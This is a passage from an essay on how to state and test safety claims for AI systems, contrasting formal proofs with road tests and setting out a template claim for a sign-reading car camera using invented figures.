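Dalrymple and colleagues' most general reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is right, but the assumptions differ in kind. A proof depends on the model containing every relevant factor. If the model omits mud, the proof still holds in the model however badly the car handles mud. A road test can reveal a factor that nobody named, although it depends on the test drives resembling later use. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers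 have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The specification can also be wrong, as with the digit classifier whose proven robustness included changes that turned one digit into another.

They therefore recommend checks during operation. If observations contradict the world model, a backup system with weaker assumptions should take over, because a car cannot just switch itself off in traffic. Such a check could react to mud without a parameter for it if mud makes the observations differ noticeably from the predictions. They also note that using an AI system can change its surroundings. For example, human drivers might drive more aggressively around automated cars once they get used to them. A million safe test miles from before that change would then no longer support the same claim.

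### What a sound claim states

Road tests, adversarial training and proofs support different parts of a safety claim, so readers must be able to see which evidence supports each part. The next table sets out a claim for the camera that reads road signs, using invented figures.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Set | Daytime fog with at least 150 metres of visibility, followed by changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value; one camera type and one software version |
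| Evidence inside the set | 97% of 20,000 test photographs read correctly under two named attacks; no proof |
| Held-out families | 81% correct on snow and 74% on warps, neither of which the developers used for training or for choosing the model |
| Share outside the set | 50 of 10,000 photographs drawn at random from use, of which the model misread 20 |
| Revision | A new camera, country or software version; a share outside the set above 1% in any city in any week |

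A threat model has to define the set of images it covers precisely enough for an outsider to decide whether a given photograph belongs to it. "Fog" alone is too vague. Anyone presenting evidence for a safety claim also has to name the attacks used to search the set for errors, because a better search may find more.

The held-out families give some indication of whether robustness extends beyond the set. They should include changes unlike those in training, since robustness transfers best between similar changes. A family stops being held out once developers use its results to choose between models, so each new version needs some fresh families.

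Estimating the share of inputs outside the set requires people to look at a random sample from actual use, or from a trial as close to it as possible. In the example, 0.5% of the photographs lie outside the set, with a sampling range of roughly 0.4% to 0.7%, and photographs that are both outside the set and misread make up about 0.2% of all inputs. A factor that never appears in the sample may still exist, but the formula for road tests shows, with 95% confidence, that it affects fewer than 3 in 10,000 photographs. Once a log of failures exists, this part should also include the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type.

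Where attackers choose the inputs, as with language models, a safety claim can instead include how long independent testers who did not know the training data needed to find a successful prompt. It can also include how many of their successful prompts used a technique missing from the developers' list. These figures apply only to the testers who took part, so the claim should also describe their skills and access to the model.

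The conditions for revising a threat model need to be set in advance, or a manufacturer can treat every new failure as an exception. A changed system needs new evidence even if its surroundings stay the same, because an update that repairs one weakness can make another worse.

Because such a claim is explicit about what it covers, people can discover if it is false. This is the best reply to a critic who objects that an openly incomplete claim gives little assurance. If the camera misreads far more than 3% of signs in fog that belongs to the set, the evidence inside the set was wrong. If 4% of photographs next month lie outside the set, the estimated share was wrong or the conditions have changed. A claim that the camera is "robust to real-world conditions" can't be tested this way, because the manufacturer can always call the conditions of a failure extraordinary.

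A claim that can be refuted may still not be useful. A manufacturer could restrict the set to clear daylight and truthfully report almost no errors inside it. Reporting the estimated share of photographs outside the set guards against this, because the manufacturer would also have to say that perhaps half the photographs its cars take are not covered.
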